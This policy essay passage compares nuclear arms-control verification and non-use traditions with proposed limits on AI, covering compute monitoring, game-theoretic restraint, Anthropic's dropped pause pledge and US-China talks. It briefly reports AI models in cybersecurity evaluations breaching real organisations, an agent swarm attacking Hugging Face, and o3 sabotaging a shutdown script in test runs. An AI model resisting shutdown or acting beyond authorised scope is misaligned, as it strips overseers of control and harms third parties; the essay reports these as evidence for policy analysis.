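OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, which led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The search missed an incident from January, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure of this fourth incident to 9 September, more than seven months after it happened.

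So the organisations best placed to notice had not noticed, and only the company whose models were responsible had a full record. That company went looking because a competitor had come forward. This is fairly strong evidence that outsiders could not enforce a rule about how AI systems behave without access to developers' records. It is weaker evidence about limits on training, because training a leading model takes a building full of chips, while a break-in can leave few traces. The companies also chose to disclose these accidents, whereas a state deliberately breaking a treaty would try to hide it.

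### Two kinds of nuclear verification

If a crossing isn't obvious, somebody has to check for it. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, complain that people writing about AI often treat two different kinds of checking as one.

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work inside a state to check that its civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, and try to detect in good time any diversion of enough material to matter for a weapon. Arms control verification, by contrast, takes place between the parties to an agreement, each of which wants to know whether the other is keeping its promises. Verification can be very intrusive, as it was under the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests.

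Krawec, in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, deliberately borrows from the IAEA. But the main AI proposals differ in which kind they need:

| Proposal | Kind of verification | What a checker would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on training by private companies | Civilian safeguards | Chip inventories and records of use |
| A US-Chinese agreement on large training runs | Between treaty parties | The same, plus military and intelligence computing |
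| A worldwide ban on superintelligence | Both | Every large computing cluster, and enough of the research to judge where it is heading |
| A ban on autonomous weapons | Between treaty parties | The weapon's software, and whether a person approved the strike |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Between treaty parties | Nuclear command systems |

A ban on superintelligence would need both safeguards on civilian computing and a way to verify military programmes, which worry the great powers most. An autonomous drone may look identical to one that needs a pilot, and its owner can change the software after an inspection. Biden and Xi agreed on a principle for nuclear launch without any means of checking compliance, and neither country seems likely to let the other's inspectors into its command system. MAIM would rely at first on espionage, though Hendrycks and Khoja hope this would lead to formal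 verification.

### Enough access to catch cheating, but not too much

Inspection has a cost besides money. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the need for monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it threatens the inspected state's security. One can write this as an inequality. Let *n* be the least access that would expose cheating in time, and *s* the most access that the inspected state can safely allow. A deal is possible only if

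*n* ≤ *s*

and this has to be true in both directions, since each party is both inspector and inspected. (Access isn't really a single quantity, because a state may happily show its electricity bills and refuse to show its software. But the inequality is good enough to show what different technologies do to the chances of a deal.)

Dual use, meaning that a technology has both civilian and military applications, can affect both sides of the inequality. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, separate two aspects of it. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses. If they look alike, inspectors have to examine them more closely, which raises *n*. The second is how far the technology is integrated into military organisations and the civilian economy. Deep integration means inspectors will see a lot that is unrelated to the agreement, which lowers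 *s*.

Violations are comparatively easy to detect with uranium because inspectors can measure how enriched it is. Typical reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction, and a weapon normally uses about 90 percent. An inspector who takes a sample at a fuel plant and measures 60 percent knows that something is wrong. The separation between reactor fuel and weapons material isn't perfect, since the same centrifuges can make both, and by the time uranium is fit for a reactor they have already done more than half the work of enriching it for a bomb.

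AI has no number that shows when a line has been crossed. A model that finds security flaws for a company to fix will find the same flaws for an attacker, and inspectors cannot tell from its weights, the values set during training, which use its owner intends. They also could not detect a copied model by checking inventory. If someone moves ten kilograms of uranium from a fuel plant to a secret workshop, the plant's stock will be ten kilograms short, but copying a model leaves the original in place.

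### Declared training runs, and the lesson of 1963

Daley (2026) works through a deliberately demanding case in *Proving the Negative*. The United States and China agree that neither will carry out a training run above a set amount of computation unless it is declared in advance and monitored. The agreement sets no caps, so both sides can keep building more capable models, but without surprising each other. Laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre operators keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical body compares those records with chip inventories and other evidence, and asks for access when it finds discrepancies.

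To confirm that a run stayed below the threshold, monitors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are, and what they are running. From the same information, the monitors could work out how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

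Daley's main claim is that fixing one verification problem can make another worse. Suppose monitors get better software for analysing the records. They can detect cheating with less data, so *n* falls, but they can also infer more secrets from whatever they receive, so the inspected state offers less and *s* falls too. With made-up numbers, if *n* drops from 6 to 4 and *s* from 5 to 3, the state still offers less than monitors need, and there is no deal despite the much better monitoring. The remaining uncertainty gives domestic opponents of the agreement a reason to demand more intrusive checks, which renews the fear of spying.

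The size of *n* is partly a political choice, as Daley's example from 1963 shows. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical analysis, and each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept. Inspections weren't their only disagreement, but the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

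Something similar could easily happen with AI, because an agreement would tend to cover whatever is easiest to see. Large training runs are visible, but Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new abilities from extra computation while they are in use, without a new training run. Better training methods also weaken any compute threshold, and a developer could split a run across several companies or countries. If monitors discover an illegal run only after its owners have trained and copied the model, the discovery comes too late to serve as a warning.

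Daley's case also assumes that both governments care more about avoiding surprises than causing them. He grants that a country that expects its lead to last would have little reason to join.

### Counting chips

The best reply to these doubts about detection is that advanced AI still depends on physical things that people can count. Its chips come from a concentrated supply chain, and its data centres use a lot of power and give off heat. Even if no detector will ever register "superintelligence", people can still hope to know where the large clusters are and roughly what they are doing.

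Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, makes the most careful case for this hope. He lists four likely similarities between the two problems. In both, verifiers have to

- restrict companies as well as governments,
- protect sensitive information,
- deal with well-resourced adversaries, and
- check a whole country's inventory of dual-use items.

The main difference he sees is that states would probably be less willing to accept burdensome verification for AI, because AI security was a fairly low priority for them when he was writing in 2023. He expected this might change.

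The nuclear record is better than the failure of 1963 suggests. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, US-Russian arms limits or test bans. But there were at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and the record wouldn't include a violation that nobody discovered. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. Early safeguards concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections. Governments then strengthened the rules considerably.

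States have also tolerated more intrusion than one might expect. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. *If you can't trust then verify* describes how American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, x-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. The inspectors could ignore smaller containers because a missile wouldn't fit in them. But a model's weights fit on a few storage drives, so the equivalent checkpoint for AI would have to be around the chips.

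Cryptography might let a state prove how it has used those chips without revealing its secrets, which would raise *s* instead of just lowering *n*. As Lawfare describes it, one party runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other only the result and proof that it ran the right program on the right data. In an AI treaty, the result might be a statement that no run on these chips had exceeded the threshold.

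*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for chips with built-in limits, a global chip registry and audits, but acknowledges that not all of these mechanisms are ready to deploy, particularly those that modify hardware. By August 2026, Daley could cite research that measured and reduced information leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he still called it "conjecture" that monitoring of large clusters could keep secrets safe from a determined state.

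Baker advises developing affordable privacy-preserving checks and meanwhile setting up a limited system that governments can extend quickly once they want to. All the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones, and he estimates that inspecting AI data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards do, or less. A monitored limit on large training runs therefore looks achievable, though it would limit industrial effort and would give little information about what the resulting models can do. Developing the monitoring may also take too long. Scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban.

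## Keeping to a line amid competition, diffusion and a short history

A clear line that everyone can monitor will still fail if rivals would rather cross it. Premise 3 is that each party does better by holding to the line if the others do, and a small game shows when this is true. Two rivals, A and B, each choose to hold to a line or to cross it. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are made up.

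| | B holds | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, *x* |
| A crosses | *x*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Mutual restraint is stable if *x*, the payoff from crossing alone, is below 3, because neither side then gains by crossing while the other holds. If *x* is above 3, each side does better by crossing whatever the other does, so both cross and get 1 each instead of the 3 each would get if both held.

A low *x* isn't quite enough, because whoever holds alone gets 0, so a side that expects its rival to cross will cross too. Suppose A thinks that B will hold with probability *p*. Holding is worth 3*p* to A on average and crossing is worth *xp* + (1 − *p*), so for *x* below 3, A should hold if

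*p* > 1/(4 − *x*)

When *x* is 1, A only has to think there is a one-third chance that B will keep to the line. The required chance rises to one-half when *x* is 2 and two-thirds when *x* is 2.5. Good monitoring and a long record of restraint both raise *p*, the chance A assigns to B's restraint, while the gains from crossing determine how high *p* has to be.

### What is a lead in AI worth?

Fear of retaliation kept *x* low for nuclear use between the superpowers, but leaders talk about AI as though *x* were enormous. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and notes that China's current economic plan aims to seize "the commanding heights" in science.

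Whether they are right depends largely on how long a lead would last. Suppose a lead is worth 5 a year, and each side gets 1 a year once the rival catches up. Over ten years, a lead of *L* years is then worth an average of 1 + 0.4*L* a year. A one-year lead makes *x* only 1.4, and *x* exceeds 3 only if the lead lasts more than five years. A superintelligence that could keep its owner ahead indefinitely would easily meet that condition, but a better model that competitors match within a year would not.

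Nuclear weapons may limit the value of a lead in AI. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy describes the conventional view that a state able to retaliate devastatingly against a nuclear attack is hard to coerce, although deterrence doesn't end coercion altogether. On this view, the loser of an AI race would still have its nuclear deterrent. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) warns that AI could weaken that protection. Shanahan (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI that reliably located mobile launchers and submarines would make a state doubt that its forces could survive a first strike.

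The danger of losing control of AI lowers *x*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses this danger to argue for slowing development. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed his call.

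Suppose that crossing alone is worth 5 if all goes well and −20 if the AI escapes control. If the chance of escape is *q*, the expected value of crossing alone is *x* = 5 − 25*q*, which falls below 3 once *q* exceeds 8%. Two governments that disagree only about *q* could therefore reach opposite decisions, one to hold and the other to race.

This danger is a much weaker reason for a government to keep to the line alone. If it expects its rival to cross, it will be exposed to the rival's accidents whatever it does, and it may think its own AI is the safer of the two.

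### Anthropic's abandoned pause commitment

Anthropic reasoned in roughly this way when it gave up a line of its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment, which Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls a "binary trigger".

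In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it finished. The second reason was an anti-regulatory political climate. The third was that one company might be unable to meet the higher safety requirements alone. (A RAND report had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".)

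Anthropic also gave a competitive reason in the policy, arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*).

The competitive argument applies when others have already crossed the line, and in that case holding alone is worse than crossing for any value of *x*. The decision is therefore better evidence that *p* was low than that AI companies will always cross a line when they benefit from it, which would mean that *x* is above 3. It is also evidence against unilateral pledges, and it came from a company with an unusually strong public commitment to caution.

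Amodei's later statements mostly fit this reading. Betz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. But a month earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) had called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposed legal speed limits instead. Someone who thinks a pause is undesirable even if everyone joins would not rate mutual restraint at 3, so the table's top left cell is also in dispute.

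### Would an agreement favour China?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the rivals' positions are too unequal for mutual restraint to work. They think American companies would obey a treaty because the law would require it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. In their view, China gains from anything that slows others down because it is behind in AI models and in the hardware for running them. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and a poor Soviet record on arms control. They want the United States to deny its adversaries chips, manufacturing tools, software and talent, and to move "as quickly as possible" itself.

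This argument depends mostly on cheating. Dodge and Hochberg think an agreement would attract China because it is behind and could catch up in secret. If both countries really stopped, the freeze would preserve the American lead, and a similar worry led the Soviet Union to reject the Baruch Plan. Dodge and Hochberg also regard verification as almost impossible. The nuclear record doesn't support a claim that strong, though the monitoring Daley describes would be hard to negotiate. Panda and McKeon add that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, which makes Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism about the two governments more persuasive than their pessimism about inspection.

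Dodge and Hochberg's own evidence also gives a reason not to race. They cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down. It did so in 79 of 100 runs when it was not instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. These were contrived tests of a model from 2025, but anyone who takes them as seriously as Dodge and Hochberg do should doubt that the winner of a race would control the AI it had built.

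Confidence-building measures are a more modest option. These voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notifications, make rivals more transparent to each other. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the US administration's new name for AI in general. Lonergan is clear that neither would restrain AI development or include verification. But they might stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and so prevent *p* from collapsing in a crisis.

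Progress has been slow. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two sides were due to talk by November, but on 17 November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks had not yet happened and that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If either government believes that *x* is far above 3, a hotline won't change that belief.

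### When the technology spreads

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the firebreak depends on restraint by very few governments. Many more parties may have to keep to an AI line. If each party independently has a 99% chance of keeping to the line for a given period, the chance that nobody crosses it is 91% with nine parties and 37% with a hundred.

Horowitz and Kahn, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), argue that the non-proliferation model fails for a general-purpose technology. They describe the model as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something outsiders can't get without them. For a bomb, that is plutonium or enriched uranium. The closest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, whose production depends on a few companies in a few countries. But smugglers have moved restricted chips to China on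 a large scale, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Export controls therefore work only for a limited time. Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but call it an "ambiguous and unproven concept".

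In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay quoted by Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Ankit Panda and Christopher LaRoche write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a usable, improvable and potentially transformative capability. A company that publishes an open-weight model lets strangers copy and improve it, which nobody has ever done with a working warhead. The company can't take the model back, and it won't know who has it. In a podcast on *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), LaRoche and Panda conclude that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

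Horowitz and Kahn argue that if freely available models are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes, controlling a few leading companies will do little to limit how people use AI. The speed of adoption supports their argument. Dodge and Hochberg report that after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Huawei built it into their products within days to weeks.

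How much diffusion weakens a line depends on where the line is drawn. It seriously threatens a ban on autonomous weapons, since a small armed group can put a downloaded model on a cheap drone, but it hardly affects a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. For superintelligence, the best argument that a line could hold is that the most capable models still come from a few firms, and the best open-weight models trail them by some months. A line at the frontier would at first need the cooperation of only those firms and their governments.

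If the lag is six months, AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks implies that a follower's model could handle tasks about 40% as long as the leader's. That gap is considerable, but if the leaders stopped at a line and the followers kept their pace, the followers would reach that line six months later. The agreement would then need many more members.

But followers might not keep their pace if the leaders stopped. Dodge and Hochberg think DeepSeek almost certainly trained its model on the outputs of Western models. If followers depend on leaders this much, a halt at the frontier would slow them too, and the halt would last longer than their lag behind the leaders.

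### A tradition takes time

Premise 4 concerns history, and AI has little relevant history. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that nuclear controls grew out of a deep and well-founded fear. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons did. Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" of an existential or catastrophic risk from AI.

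The evidence has grown since 2023, but it still includes nothing like Hiroshima. Amodei concedes that the attack on Hugging Face is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He finds it alarming because of what a more capable swarm might do, but such a forecast moves people less than photographs of a destroyed city.

Nuclear weapons had no tradition of non-use in 1950 either. They had gone unused for only five years, and Dulles had yet to begin his campaign against the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons. So the lack of a tradition doesn't rule out a line for AI, but something else would have to sustain that line in its early years. It is unclear whether AI will allow enough time for a tradition to form.

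Over 19 years, the period Johnson could point to, a capability that doubled every 4.7 months would double 48 times. That trend is unlikely to last so long, but the comparison gives some idea of how much the technology could change before a tradition matured. Fast growth doesn't necessarily defeat a threshold. The largest Soviet bomb, tested in 1961, was over 3,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the firebreak survived because it never depended on yield. A rule that a human must approve each attack could likewise survive great improvements in AI, but a rule that sets a maximum capability would come under more pressure every year.

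Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels would greatly reduce the risk. That may be enough time for research on controlling AI, but it is very little time to establish a tradition of keeping to a line.

A line against building superintelligence is also hard to establish because restraint only counts when someone could have done otherwise. The United States could have used nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam and did not, and each war added to the record of non-use. Nobody has yet been able to build a superintelligence, so the fact that nobody has done so adds nothing to a comparable record. A tradition of not building it could begin only when some company or government was able to and visibly declined, and by then a single defection might be irreversible. Anthropic's pause commitment illustrates the problem on a small scale. The company withdrew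 it after 29 months, before reaching the higher levels where it would have been hardest to keep.

Restraint in building is possible, however. Afina and Lewis suggest studying the control of human gene editing, where scientists had the ability but mostly held back. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genomes of twin girls, other scientists condemned him and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. The line survived that breach, but *x* was low, since no country expected gene-edited babies to give it a decisive advantage over its rivals.

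### Human control of nuclear launch

The closest thing to an AI firebreak today is Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement, which affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It limits use and is binary in form, since either a person decides or a machine does. Few states have to keep to it, and they can still integrate AI into everything else.

The agreement also requires little of either leader. AI Frontiers suggests that it was easy to reach because neither would have considered crossing the line anyway. In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford agrees that leaders are unlikely to hand over their most important decision to a computer, but gives one counterexample. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", apparently to launch its remaining arsenal automatically if sensors confirmed a nuclear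 attack and the system had lost contact with the leadership.

Crossing the line could also benefit a state. An enemy may not believe a leader's threat to launch, because the leader can always back down, but a machine set to launch removes that choice. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that AI could make nuclear threats more effective in this way. A state that feared losing its leadership in a first strike might find this tempting, as Moscow apparently did.

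The statement is non-binding and unverified, and its central term, human control, is vague. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, explains that a launch decision follows a long process involving sensors, intelligence analysis and planning. AI in any of these could shape what a president believes without the president knowing, and people under time pressure tend to trust machines too much. If a president with minutes to decide orders a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human has made the decision, but it is hard to say that humans were in control.

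Governments have used wording that covers more of this process. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan notes that similar words appeared in a draft of the US declaration on military AI but not in the final version.

By December 2026 the US-Chinese statement was two years old, and there was no known case of either country breaching it or of events putting it to the test. China's account of the September summit included the broader principle that "AI must be kept under human control". Repeating a commitment helped establish the nuclear line, but this broader version no longer refers to a single act that a government either carries out or does not.
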